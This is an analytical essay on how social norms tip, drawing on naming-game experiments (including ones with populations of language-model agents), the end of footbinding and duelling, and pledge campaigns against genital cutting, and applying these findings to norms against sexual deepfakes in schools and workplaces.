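Three of the six ten-member societies changed their norm, compared with none in the baseline condition. But members of the ten-member societies earned less on average than those in any other condition. The transition lasted longer, and people paid penalties throughout. A measure can make a norm more likely to change and still increase the harm done during the transition, which a count of successes would miss.

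### Committed minorities and AI agents

Researchers have also run the naming game with AI agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used groups of 24 or 48 copies of a language model. The agents chose between letters and gained points when their choices matched. They remembered their last few encounters. After a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always chose another.

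The share of agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%. With one model, a group sometimes abandoned its letter before any agents tried to change it. The estimates for human societies collected in the paper also vary widely, from 0.3% for some changes in language and politics to 40% for women in corporate leadership.

Much of the variation among the agents came from which letter was already established. Groups tended to drift towards certain letters, even when individual agents started with no preference, and it took a far larger minority to replace those letters than to establish them. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which 3% of agents could move a group from one convention to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. If human norms are at all like this, a class has no single tipping point. The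 minority that could make sharing deepfakes acceptable might be much smaller or much larger than the one that could make it unacceptable again.

Other results suggest caution about applying any of these numbers to people. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a version of Centola's test on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two models tipped with a committed minority of 20%, five needed 30% or 40%, two did not tip even at 40%, and two never formed a convention. In one model, presenting the agents' character descriptions as a table instead of a sentence stopped conventions from forming.

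Critics have suggested that such agents may only be repeating published experiments from their training data. Bin Tareaf's experiment suggests a simpler reason for some of their agreement, that the agents shared a tendency to pick the same names and so agreed quickly. When each agent saw the possible names in a different order, most models still reached a convention but took about one and a half to two and a half times as long. The models in both studies were also small or dated, so it is uncertain whether the results apply even to current AI systems.

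An experiment that mixes people with AI agents is more informative about human groups. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 127 people joined groups of 24 in which the share of agents ranged from none to 75%. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired members described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's descriptions. Compared with the all-human group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike when agents made up an eighth of the group, but 23% less alike when they made up a third. At 75%, agreement recovered, with people largely adopting the agents' way of describing the shapes. They listed triangles and squares where they might have described a sitting rabbit, and they told the researchers that they agreed less with the result.

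In another group, the agents again made up a third of the members, and the researchers instructed them to stick to their own descriptions, which made them more like a committed minority. They had more influence over the content, but the group agreed even less. In Centola's game, a committed minority of that size would have won over the rest of the group, but these agents did not.

People were also less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI, except in the group where agents were the large majority. This might mean that automated accounts posing as ordinary members could do more to make sexual deepfakes seem acceptable in an online forum than accounts labelled as AI. However, judging by the number of participants, each condition had only one group, so the exact percentages could depend heavily on who happened to be in that group.

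### From names and colours to sexual deepfakes

Centola's and Andreoni's participants replaced a norm they already had. Centola's groups had all settled on a name before the confederates began promoting another, and any of a large number of names could have won. Many schools may not yet have a settled norm about sexual deepfakes, although pupils do have norms about cruelty and about sharing real nudes. A smaller minority might be enough to set a first norm, because it would not have to replace an existing one. Chen's experiment concerned a first convention, but when agents made up an eighth of the group, they seem to have adapted to the people more than the people adapted to them. Those agents were not committed to any particular convention, so it remains unclear how few determined pupils could set the norm for a class.

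Those pupils could also set a harmful norm. Centola and colleagues mention bullying in teenagers' chat groups as behaviour that a small group might make acceptable, and suggest that governments could use paid posters in the same way to steer discussion online. An article in Medical Brief adds trolling and public outbursts of racism. A few boys who post fakes every day and ignore all complaints are a committed minority, and five of them would make up 25% of a class of 20. They may also have an advantage over pupils who object, because objectors usually put up with something unpleasant now in the hope of a better norm later, whereas boys who enjoy posting fakes are rewarded immediately.

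An opinion poll is a poor way to find such a minority. About 25% of respondents in Desroches and colleagues' survey accepted sexual deepfakes or felt neutral about them, which matches Centola's number but measures something different. Confederates in the naming game pushed their alternative at every encounter and never gave way, whereas a person who feels neutral about deepfakes will probably go along with their friends and might join a cascade in either direction. The respondents were also scattered across England and Wales, while tipping happens among people who deal with each other repeatedly. The few adults in Umbach's survey who admitted making or sharing sexual deepfakes are closer to a committed minority, but some of them might stop if their friends objected.

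The games fit the audience norm fairly well. A classmate who stays friends with the girl in a fake picture risks most when nobody else does, and less with each person who joins in. If three or four pupils sat with her at lunch on the first day, the rest might find it easy to do the same. The games fit the maker norm less well, because everyone in Andreoni's experiment eventually wanted the change, while some boys will keep wanting to make these pictures. If the audience norm tipped, those boys could still lose the classmates who laugh at the pictures.

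In the case of cloned voices, an employer can change the incentives directly. An employee who is the only one to call the manager back before making a payment risks looking slow or distrustful, which corresponds to the penalty p. If the manager tells the whole staff in one meeting that nobody will get into trouble for checking, this removes most of that penalty and makes the new rule common knowledge, so no employee has to risk going first.

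## How footbinding and duelling ended

Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China, whereas the norms in laboratory games are about an hour old. Breaking a laboratory norm costs a few dollars, but a family that gave up footbinding put a daughter's marriage prospects at risk. Yet in many places the practice disappeared within a generation. Duelling also ended fairly quickly in Britain, after centuries of laws and sermons against it. Scholars disagree about why these practices ended, and therefore about how much a planned campaign can achieve.

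### Why no family could stop alone

A mother usually started binding her daughter's feet when the girl was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and wrapped the foot in a tight bandage, which the girl wore day and night. The first six to ten years were extremely painful. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) cites an estimate that perhaps 10% of girls did not survive. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, the anthropologists Bossen and Gates estimate that nearly 200 million women had bound feet in the nineteenth century, though they admit that any such figure is partly guesswork.

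Mackie, a political scientist, argues that loving parents did this because they thought no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet. Suppose that a family with a daughter and a family with a son each settle on a custom before they meet. To both of them, a marriage is worth 2 if the bride has natural feet, and 1 if she has bound feet, because binding damages her health and her ability to work. If their customs don't match, there is no marriage and both get 0. The numbers are invented, but the structure is Mackie's:

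| Payoffs (daughter's family, son's family) | Son's family wants bound feet | Son's family wants natural feet |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter's family binds | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Daughter's family doesn't bind | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both families would do best in the bottom-right cell. But if they start in the top-left cell, a family that changes alone gets nothing.

A custom like footbinding can survive among people who dislike it. In 1865 the missionary Justus Doolittle reported that some Chinese people thought binding useless but felt obliged to conform to secure a proper marriage. Their position was much like that of the participants in Andreoni's baseline condition, nearly all of whom came to prefer green but kept choosing blue.

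### How the pledges worked

Mackie credits the reformers with three measures. They taught people about the harms of binding and the advantages of natural feet, in terms that made sense in Chinese culture. They spread the news that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet and thought less of China for doing so. And they formed associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

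Missionaries founded the first such association for their converts in 1874, borrowing the idea from the American pledge to give up alcohol. The first national effort began in 1895, when Western women in Shanghai started the Natural Foot Society. A Chinese society followed in 1897 and eventually had 300,000 members. That was fewer than one in a thousand of China's 450 million people, too few to end footbinding across the whole country at once. But most families married locally, so a few dozen households could make up a large share of the families whose children might marry one another.

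The promise about sons made the promise about daughters easier to keep. If parents had pledged only to stop binding, their daughters would still have had to find husbands among families that wanted bound feet. By also pledging that their sons would not marry women with bound feet, members provided husbands for each other's daughters.

Mackie uses a diagram to show how many families this takes. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Let q be the share of families in a marriage market that have given up binding. Suppose natural feet are worth 5q − 2 to a family, because a daughter's prospects improve as more families accept her, and binding is worth q, because small feet stand out more as they become rarer. When everyone binds, binding is worth 0 and natural feet are worth −2. When nobody else binds, binding is worth 1 and natural feet are worth 3.

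If 40% of families pledge together, natural feet are worth 0 to them, the same as they had when everyone bound. Any larger group is better off than before. But families outside the association still do better by binding until q reaches 50%, the tipping threshold. If education makes natural feet seem worth 0.5 more and binding 0.5 less, the tipping threshold falls to 25%. An association with 40% of families has then already passed it, and the rest follow.

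Members are tempted to break the pledge until the tipping threshold is reached. At 45%, a member who quietly bound a daughter's feet would get 0.45 instead of 0.25. Mackie therefore seems too optimistic in writing that the temptation ends once there are enough member families to be better off together. The temptation is presumably why it helped to make the pledges public, since breaking one damaged a family's honour.

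### Two failed bans and a fast ending

China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 with intimidating penalties, and failed entirely. An edict of 1847 also failed. On Mackie's account, the bans failed because a family that obeyed would avoid the penalty but still have an unmarriageable daughter, unless it could expect other families to obey too.

By contrast, in Ting county, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing, the share with bound feet was 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. Mackie takes these figures from a survey that the sociologist Sidney Gamble published in 1943. He describes them as shares of the population, but they must refer to girls born around those dates, because women whose feet were bound in the 1890s were still alive in 1919. The figures therefore show how quickly parents stopped binding their daughters' feet. Women whose feet were already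 bound lived with them for decades more.

The republican government banned footbinding in 1912, and the ban succeeded in many places. Leading Chinese opinion had already turned against the custom by 1908, so the government was partly confirming a change under way, much as the Royal Spanish Academy did with spelling.

Other marriage customs changed far more slowly than footbinding, which suggests that general modernisation isn't enough to explain why footbinding ended. In a survey of Chinese cities, parents had arranged 54% of marriages between 1900 and 1938, and still arranged 20% in the early 1950s. Mackie concludes that the campaign against footbinding was decisive, though the comparison doesn't rule out an economic change that affected footbinding but not arranged marriage.

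### The value of girls' handwork

Bossen and Gates think footbinding had an economic purpose. A girl with bound feet sat still and could spend long hours spinning or weaving, and her family could sell what she made. They interviewed just under 1,800 elderly women across rural China, according to CNN (2017), and found that binding lasted longest where making cloth at home was still profitable. One woman was seven when her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, and she had to walk home and start spinning at once. In their view, footbinding died out when factory cloth made this work worthless.

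Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips tested this in *Economic correlates of footbinding* (2018), using interviews with 7,683 women from inland China. In Sichuan, women who had done handwork for sale, wages or exchange as girls had about 65% higher odds of having had bound feet than other women of similar age and family wealth from the same county. The estimate for 11 other provinces was about the same size but less certain. Women who had heard of a ban on footbinding as girls were no less likely to have had their feet bound.

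These results don't establish that mothers bound their daughters' feet for the sake of the work. Binding started at about five on average, while girls who learned to spin did so at about 11. Some mothers may have planned that far ahead, but girls who could not walk far may also have ended up with indoor work as a result. The finding about bans is also weaker than it looks, because the analysis compares women within the same county. If officials enforced a ban across a whole county, it could have reduced binding there without creating a difference between women who had heard of it and women who hadn't.

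Researchers in the same tradition have challenged the view that families bound girls' feet to help them marry well. In *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China*, Brown, Bossen and colleagues (2012) found that 99% of the 7,314 rural women in their sample married, although only about two-thirds had ever had bound feet. In most regions, though not in Sichuan, binding made no significant difference to a woman's chances of marrying into a wealthier household. Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that women nevertheless believed it would help, and that their mothers probably did too.

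Mackie's account can partly accommodate this, because parents act on what they expect. Most of these women were also born after 1905, when the custom was already failing, so their marriages are weak evidence of what would have happened to an unbound girl in 1880. But if a daughter with natural feet could in fact marry well by the 1920s, her family could have stopped binding without waiting for others. It only needed to learn this, and seeing a neighbour's unbound daughter marry well might have worked as well as a pledge.

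Taiwan, which Japan ruled from 1895, is a better comparison because the campaign there started about a decade before the economic change. From that year, the colonial government ran newspaper campaigns, sent health professionals into schools and sponsored natural-foot societies led by local elites. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) uses censuses to track footbinding among the Hoklo, the island's largest ethnic group. In 1905, 75–80% of women over 25 had bound feet, compared with 68% of those aged 16 to 20 and 55% of those aged 11 to 15. So parents had begun to stop binding their daughters' feet after ten years of campaigning, when sugarcane still covered less than 4% of farmland.

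The campaign did almost nothing for women who already had bound feet. By 1905 only 0.7% of them had taken the bindings off for good. The sugar industry boomed over the next ten years, and by 1915 the figure was 63%. A plot of cane took about 79 days of women's work, compared with 16 days for the same plot of rice, so a woman's labour was worth much more if she could walk to the fields. Where cane's share of the land was one standard deviation higher, the share of women who had unbound their feet was about 19 percentage points higher. To check that cane was the cause, Cheng and colleagues used railways that carried only cane, which are unlikely to have changed women's lives in other ways.

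They also found support for the marriage motive. The Hakka, a neighbouring group who often intermarried with the Hoklo, did not bind feet or look for brides with bound feet. Hoklo women were less likely to have bound feet where more Hakka lived, with a sharp drop once the Hakka made up about 6% of a village. Hoklo families could presumably stop binding more safely where enough men would marry women with unbound feet. The pledges Mackie describes would have had the same effect.

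The two explanations are therefore compatible. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (Fan and Wu, 2023) combines them in a single theory, in which parents bind to compete in the marriage market but do so less when binding means losing more of a woman's labour. In the example with invented numbers, cheap factory cloth that made binding worth 1 less would lower the tipping threshold from 50% to 25% without any education. The relative importance of the two explanations still matters to anyone who wants to copy the pledges. If cheap cloth was the main cause, the same associations might have failed fifty years earlier, and they might fail now against a practice that is becoming more profitable.

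### The women who had already complied

Although footbinding ended quickly, many people did not benefit. The 1912 ban did not reach every village, and some families resisted it. NPR's *Painful Memories for China's Footbinding Survivors* describes Liuyicun, a textile village in Yunnan where binding continued in secret. Zhou Guizhen's mother fooled inspectors by putting big shoes over her daughter's bandaged feet. In Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips's survey, 24% of the women with bound feet said their feet had become infected.

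A 1997 study, *Consequences of foot binding among older women in Beijing, China*, found deformities from binding in 38% of women aged 80 or over and 18% of those in their seventies, who were born after the ban. Women with bound feet fell more often, had weaker hip bones and found it harder to get up from a chair without help.

Women who already had bound feet also suffered from the campaign. In Shanxi province, the warlord Yan Xishan sent inspectors to examine women's feet and force them to unbind. "I pity you so, you ignorant women," he told them. According to a review of Dorothy Ko's *Cinderella's Sisters* in the London Review of Books, one woman held up a twisted fried pastry to an inspector and promised to unbind her feet if he could turn it back into dough. Girls could recover quickly after unbinding, but older women's bones had set.

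Fines were not very effective either. Women told Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips's interviewers that they had unbound their feet to avoid a fine and bound them again once the danger had passed, so some endured the pain of unbinding for nothing. In Shanxi, the share of women with bound feet fell from 17.8% to 8.6% between 1928 and 1934, but some of that fall may be due to women unbinding only for the inspection or to older women dying.

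Sources disagree about whether Taiwan treated adults this way. Conlon (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú*, writes that the authorities forced women to unbind after the 1915 ban, causing considerable physical and psychological pain. Cheng and colleagues write that the ban covered young girls and allowed adults to keep their bindings. According to their figures, most of the unbinding happened before the ban.

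Xue Shaohui, a Chinese educator at the end of the nineteenth century, wanted a gentler approach that would end the binding of girls but leave older women alone. This could have protected girls without humiliating women whose feet were already bound. Shaming may have made the new norm clearer to parents, but nobody seems to have measured whether it saved any girls. Most of the women it hurt had no say in the binding, since their mothers had bound their feet when they were small.

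### Pledges in Senegal

In 1996 Mackie predicted that similar pledges could end female genital cutting, which many African families also treated as a condition of marriage. The following year, women in Malicounda Bambara, a Senegalese village of about 3,000 people, arrived at the idea independently. They were attending a basic education programme run by Tostan, a non-governmental organisation. When a class on women's health turned to cutting, the women refused to discuss it for several days, then began comparing experiences and realised that cutting had caused harms they had thought were unrelated. They persuaded their husbands and the village's leaders, and on 31 July 1997 the village publicly renounced cutting.

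Mackie's *Female Genital Cutting* recounts how the news spread through families who married each other. People in the nearby village of Keur Simbara felt they couldn't stop cutting without consulting their relatives in ten other villages. Two men, one of them a 66-year-old imam, spent eight weeks going from village to village. In February 1998, representatives of 13 villages with 8,000 people made a joint declaration. Another 18 villages from a different region and ethnic group followed in June.

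This is strong support for a prediction, and the detail about relatives fits the theory well. But the account comes from the theory's author, and a declaration doesn't show that cutting stopped. In a 2009 evaluation of the Tostan programme by Nafissatou Diop and Ian Askew, mothers in participating villages reported that fewer of their daughters aged ten or under had been cut than before, while mothers in comparison villages reported no significant fall. This suggests that the programme reduced cutting but didn't end it. The result also relies on what mothers told interviewers, and those in participating villages had reasons to conceal cutting because Senegal had banned it in 1999 and their villages had pledged to stop.

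Besides the pledge, the programme taught literacy, health and problem-solving over about 18 months. Mackie thinks people trusted what it taught about cutting because its other lessons had proved useful. Mackie and LeJeune's *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices* (2009) later revised the theory to give more weight to social approval and moral belief, alongside marriage prospects. Evidence from Sudan has since raised doubts about whether families there were coordinating at all.

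### Duelling and ridicule

A gentleman who refused a duel risked the contempt of other gentlemen, whatever he thought of duelling. In 1829 the Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of dishonesty and refused to apologise. Duelling was illegal, the Church condemned it, and Wellington himself did not much like it, but the two men fought with pistols. Wellington fired and missed, and Winchilsea then fired into the air. If Wellington had killed Winchilsea, he would have faced trial in the House of Lords and had to resign from the cabinet.

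The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah uses this duel in *The Honor Code* to argue that laws and moral arguments had little effect on duelling for centuries. Duelling even became more common during the Napoleonic Wars. In his view, it ended when the meaning of honour changed. A popular press and wider literacy let ordinary people watch and laugh at aristocrats. Merchants, lawyers and doctors also took up duelling, so it no longer marked a man out as a gentleman. Cartoonists mocked the Wellington duel, and Appiah thinks that ridicule did more than morality to end the custom.

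In terms of social norms, Appiah is describing a change in the reference network. An aristocrat who cared only about the opinion of other aristocrats could ignore everybody else's. Once he also cared how newspapers portrayed him, he could lose more respect by fighting a duel than by refusing.

Appiah tells a similar story about footbinding, and extends the argument to the end of British slavery. In China, foreign opinion mattered most. In 1898, three years after a humiliating naval defeat by Japan, the reformist official Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing made the Chinese "objects of ridicule so much as footbinding". Chinese people had criticised binding for centuries, but Kang could now present it as a threat to the nation's standing.

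The historian David Brion Davis, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, is only partly convinced. He agrees that the arguments against duelling were old and that changes in social class came first. But those changes could have given the old moral and legal arguments new force, in which case the arguments did matter. Davis also notes that Appiah doesn't explain where the new idea of honour came from or whether it lasted. Ridicule didn't end duelling at once, since a man died in a duel in England as late as 1852.

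Other countries make Appiah's explanation look incomplete. In France and Germany, duelling remained fairly common until the First World War, although middle-class men took it up there too. French politicians and journalists fought duels, as did German students and reserve officers. If duelling lost its honour because middle-class men adopted it, it should have declined in those countries as well. One difference is that a German officer could lose his commission for declining a challenge, while the British army declared in 1844 that it was honourable to apologise for an insult and to accept an apology. Officers were among the men most likely to fight, so the declaration may have mattered as much as the cartoons, though it came late enough that it may partly have resulted from the same change in opinion.

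### An honourable reason to refuse

In *The Regulation of Social Meaning* (1995), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig discussed why ordinary bans on duelling failed. A duel was supposed to show that a man cared more about his honour than his life. The threat of prison or execution gave him another danger to face bravely, and refusing to fight because of the law also looked like cowardice. Juries were also reluctant to convict a gentleman for doing what his peers expected.

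Lessig thought that barring duellists from public office was a better approach. Gentlemen believed they had a duty to serve the public, so a man could refuse a challenge by saying that duelling would disqualify him from office and that this duty came before his own quarrel. Other people could no longer be sure that he was afraid. The penalty therefore made refusing less dishonourable as well as making fighting less attractive.

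Several American states adopted such bars, and Kentucky's officeholders still swear they have never fought a duel. But duelling continued in the South until about the Civil War, so the bars were evidently not enough on their own. An excuse works only if the people whose opinion matters accept it, and a bar on office has no force if legislators exempt their friends.

### What carries over to sexual deepfakes

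Sexual deepfakes are a new practice. Unlike footbinding, they are not something parents believe their children need in order to marry, and few people would lose a lifetime's standing if the practice ended. That should make a norm against them easier to establish, but delay lets more pupils get used to the pictures. The economic trend is also less favourable than it was for Chinese reformers, because factory cloth made footbinding less useful, while AI keeps making deepfakes cheaper.

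A more important difference is who gets hurt. Parents who bound their daughters' feet wanted the best for them, and both families in the marriage game preferred an outcome without binding. Duellists risked their own lives. A boy who makes a fake nude harms somebody else and may like things as they are. A pledge among boys not to make such pictures would not enforce itself in the way Mackie describes, because a boy could break it in secret and still enjoy the result.

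The pledge fits the audience norm better, because standing by a girl in a fake picture is riskiest for a pupil who does it alone. Pupils could promise not to make or share such pictures, and not to drop anyone who appears in one. The second promise works like the promise about sons in China, because it guarantees in advance that somebody will accept a person who would otherwise be rejected for being different. It would have to come from pupils who spend time together, because 300,000 signatures on a national website might not include any of the girl's friends.

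Ridicule could help with the norm against making sexual deepfakes. Showing off is among the most common reasons people give for making them, and a boy can't show off with something his friends find pathetic. But ridicule is hard to direct only at the people responsible. The campaign in Shanxi ended up mocking the women with bound feet, and a school assembly that dwelt on how degrading these pictures are could easily humiliate the girls in them.

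Lessig's idea may be the easiest to use. A boy who refuses to look at a picture because it is wrong risks seeming prudish to his friends. If his football team drops anyone caught sharing one, he can say he doesn't want to miss the season. Employers could use the same approach against cloned voices by requiring a call back before any large payment.

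## Why a push for change often fails to spread

A public pledge can end a custom that families follow mainly because other families do. Mackie thought female genital cutting was such a custom, and development agencies have spent millions of dollars a year on programmes based on that idea. If the idea is right, families who marry one another should cut nearly all their girls or almost none. Suppose a marriage is worth 4 to a family, cutting a daughter does harm equal to 1 through pain and medical risk, and two families can marry only if they share the same practice. A family is then better off cutting only if more than 62.5% of families do. Every family ends up cutting if the share starts above that level, and every family stops if it starts below.

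### Cutting rates in Sudan

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this prediction in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira (*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, 2015). They didn't trust surveys, because parents can usually guess what a visiting researcher thinks of cutting, so they looked for henna instead. Families in Gezira put henna on a girl's feet when they have her cut, and at no other time in her early childhood. They usually do this by the summer before she starts school at six, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. In June and July 2013, photographers photographed new pupils' feet, and doctors at the usual medical examination also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for being cut. Together they collected data on about 2,300 girls.

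In one community every girl had been cut. The other 44 had rates between zero and 100%, and these rose smoothly from the lowest to the highest, with no gap that would divide the communities into cutting and non-cutting groups. A statistical model that gave each community its own rate fitted the data far better than one with two types of community.

One village might still contain two groups of intermarrying families with opposite norms. To check this, the researchers asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. Answers were mixed in every community, and a version of the marriage game that included both choosy and relaxed families still predicted rates near zero or 100%. Another 2,260 adults took an implicit association test, which measures whether people link drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. If two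 norms coexisted, the scores should have clustered around two values, but they formed a single cluster.

The prediction assumes that each community has settled. If cutting was declining everywhere at different speeds, many communities would have middling rates for a while. But the change is supposed to be quick, so it would be odd to catch 44 out of 45 in the middle of it. Efferson and colleagues claim that families in Gezira are not collectively trapped in the way the theory describes, not that coordination is irrelevant to every family. They didn't test a programme, and Vogt told Rasha Dewedar of SciDev.Net that the results could be different elsewhere, although another paper had found similar variation in West Africa.

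The norm theorists Bicchieri and Marini (2015) replied within a month in *Female Genital Mutilation*. They accept that cutting may not be a convention for matching brides with husbands, but argue that families who practise it are often still responding to what they think others do and expect. In data from 27 African countries, changes in cutting over time were more closely related to social expectations and trust in institutions than to economic development. Because these are comparisons between countries, they can't show what any one family responds to.

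The reply is plausible, because next-door neighbours can have different reference networks. The single cluster of test scores is only weak evidence against it, since the test measured attitudes and people can follow a social norm they dislike. But if neighbours' reference networks can differ in any pattern, hardly any set of cutting rates could refute the theory, and an agency wouldn't know which families to bring together for a pledge. Vogt, quoted by the University of Zurich, warned that a public declaration might only gather the families who were already inclined to stop. This could be one reason the programme in Senegal reduced cutting without ending it.

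### Converting the willing or the resistant

*The promise and the peril of using social influence* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) starts from the threshold model of riots and adds differences between people one at a time, to explain how families could care about conforming and still live in villages with no common practice. An intervention converts some people directly, and a spillover is any further change among people who follow those converts.

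If every family had the same threshold, an intervention that converted more than that share would bring along the rest. But families value the old practice to different degrees. Some worry mostly about a daughter's health, while others believe that cutting makes her a moral woman. Each would follow a large enough majority, but how large it must be varies from family to family.

Suppose twelve people are choosing between an old option and a new one, and each will switch once a certain share of the group has switched. Their thresholds are 26%, 39%, 46%, 52%, 58%, 62%, 67%, 71%, 76%, 80%, 85% and 92%. An intervention permanently converts four of them, a third of the group. If those four are the most willing, nobody follows, because the next person needs 58%. If they are the most resistant, the person with a threshold of 26% follows. That makes five people, or 42%, which is enough for the person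 who needs 39%. Six people are enough for the one who needs 46%, seven bring in two more, and nine bring in the remaining three.

Converting the most willing people therefore wastes much of the effort, because they would have followed anyway. But targeting the most resistant people doesn't always work. If all twelve people valued the old option a little more, so that each threshold was 15 percentage points higher, nobody else would follow after the same four resistant people were converted.

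These thresholds come from an experiment in *Social tipping our way* (Efferson, Ehret and colleagues, 2024). Groups of 12 played a game in which players earned more by matching their partner's choice, and most earned more if everyone chose the old option. After 15 rounds, the researchers gave four or eight members a bonus that favoured the new option. They scored the result from −1 to 1, where 0 means no more people switched than the researchers had targeted, and 1 means everyone switched. A second experiment used a smaller bonus that was barely enough, in theory, to move the most resistant players.

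| Members targeted | Predicted result with the large incentive | Average spillover, large incentive | Average spillover, small incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four most willing | No spread | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Eight most willing | No spread | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Four most resistant | Everyone changes | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Eight most resistant | Everyone changes | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Four resistant converts did about as well as eight willing ones. The model predicted that eight willing converts would leave four holdouts, but they usually won the holdouts over, so people evidently gave way more easily than their payoffs implied.

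The groups with four willing converts mostly got stuck in disagreement, but their members earned more on average than those in groups where four resistant converts had led everyone to switch. The holdouts were the people who most valued the old option. By the game's payoffs, they would average about 211 points a round by keeping it, compared with 200 if everyone switched. *When norm change hurts* (2024) develops this result, which is a reason not to assume that a successful change benefits the people who make it. The result matters less for sexual deepfakes, because the girl in the picture has the most to lose from the old practice and the game has no player in her position.

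In practice, resistant people are also harder to convert. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr cite a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities in which the people most in favour of cutting beforehand were the least likely to respond. When they included this pattern in their simulations, most of the advantage of targeting resistant people disappeared. The size of the spillover depended far more on people's existing preferences than on whom the intervention targeted. A bigger campaign could still convert more people directly, but others might not follow them.

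People who are persuaded to change can also change back. *Activating cultural evolution for good when people differ from each other* (Efferson, Vogt and von Flüe) gives the example of a campaign against eating beef. The campaign reaches half the population and persuades three-fifths of them to stop, which is 30% of everyone. A third of these converts then start eating beef again because they are teased at barbecues. If nobody else gives up beef, the campaign has changed the behavior of only 20% of the population, so social influence has made it less effective.

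### Separate networks and rival groups

The twelve people in the example could all see one another, but most people mix with others who think as they do, which sociologists call homophily. In the simulations, this sometimes helped a small intervention, because the new behaviour could take hold in one cluster of friends without first becoming common everywhere. The behaviour then had trouble reaching the next cluster, though. With larger interventions, stronger homophily usually meant smaller spillovers, and if resistant people also ignored the intervention, there was often no spillover.

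Choosing people at random worked best in these divided populations because it placed a few converts in most clusters. It is also more practical, since nobody has to find out in advance who is willing and who is resistant.

Group identity is a more serious obstacle. The last version of the model has two groups, and each person responds to their own group with probability β and to the other group with probability 1 − β. People tend to copy the majority of their own group but do the opposite of the majority in the other. If β is close to 1, a change can spread much as before. As β falls towards 0.5, the groups may settle on the same mixture of old and new behaviour, with fewer people changing, or one group may give up the practice while the other keeps it to be different. Identity greatly reduced the spillovers, except in some cases with a small intervention and strong conformity within each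 group.

Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested the effect of identity on 805 Americans around the 2020 presidential election. They formed 68 groups of about 12, each all Democrats or all Republicans. Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #, and the rest between pictures of a triumphant Joe Biden and a triumphant Donald Trump. In every group, randomly paired members earned 200 points each if they chose the same option and 50 if they didn't. Once a group had settled on one option, about half its members, chosen at random, began to earn 350 points for picking the other, whatever their partner did.

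| Choosing the new option at the end | Symbols | Political pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Members with the new incentive | 94% | 66% |
| Members without it | 76% | 22% |

The average spillover was 0.69 with symbols and −0.13 with pictures, which isn't significantly different from zero. The groups with pictures kept disagreeing, and after the incentives changed, their members earned less on average than members of the groups with symbols. Participants who felt more hostile to the other side were less willing to change. Ehret and colleagues describe the link between choice and identity as trivial, but asking a Democrat to click on a picture of a victorious Trump in November 2020 was quite provocative. The experiment shows that identity can stop a norm from tipping even when people would earn more by changing, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory.

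A ban can provoke this kind of resistance if people see it as the work of outsiders. In 1956 a council of local male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya banned genital cutting, but many people regarded the council as a tool of the colonial government. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr recount that thousands of people defied the ban over the next three years, often at great expense to their families, and some girls cut each other with razor blades. One of their motives was to assert their own culture against an outside threat. The Manchu ban on footbinding may have failed partly for a similar reason, since the Manchus had conquered China only a generation earlier.

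Ehret and colleagues suggest weakening the link between a practice and an identity before trying to change the practice. They give the example of an advertisement during the Covid-19 pandemic in which CNN said that a mask was not a political statement and then asked people to wear one. They know of no evidence that it worked, and conservative Republicans were unlikely to believe CNN. Another approach is to offer a substitute, such as a different ceremony to mark a girl's coming of age. They cite a field experiment in Malawi in which substitutes reduced early marriage and teenage pregnancy.

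Films may be a gentler way to avoid a clash of identities. In a 2016 study, Vogt and colleagues used films to change attitudes to cutting in Sudan. Efferson's blog post about *The promise and the peril of using social influence* explains that the films presented cutting as a dispute between individuals within one culture, not one between cultures. Because villages were already divided, viewers could side with an opponent of cutting without siding with foreigners. The filmmakers could therefore use the same mixture of practices that makes a cascade unlikely. But a parent can think better of uncut girls and still have a daughter cut, so a change in attitudes is weaker evidence than a fall in cutting.

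### A school class and an anonymous forum

None of these studies involved people who make sexual deepfakes, and those people have less reason to conform than parents do. A boy who makes fake nudes gains nothing from matching the majority who don't, and he can get amusement or admiration from a few friends even if most people disapprove.

In the model's terms, he may have no threshold at all. Suppose two boys in a class of twelve are like this and the other ten pupils come to reject deepfakes. The two boys can still use a nudify app to make a picture of every girl in the class, whereas if ten out of twelve families in a village stopped cutting, most of its daughters would be safe. The share of people who have changed their minds is therefore a poor guide to the remaining harm.

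Objectors can still affect what someone gains by making a fake. A boy who shows one to his classmates needs them to be impressed, and many of them probably have ordinary thresholds and will go along with the others. They see each other every day, know who said what, and can't easily leave. A committed minority could win over these bystanders, and the boy would lose his audience and perhaps some friends. A workplace is similar, because colleagues depend on one another for help and recommendations, and a man who shares a fake of a co-worker has a reputation to lose.

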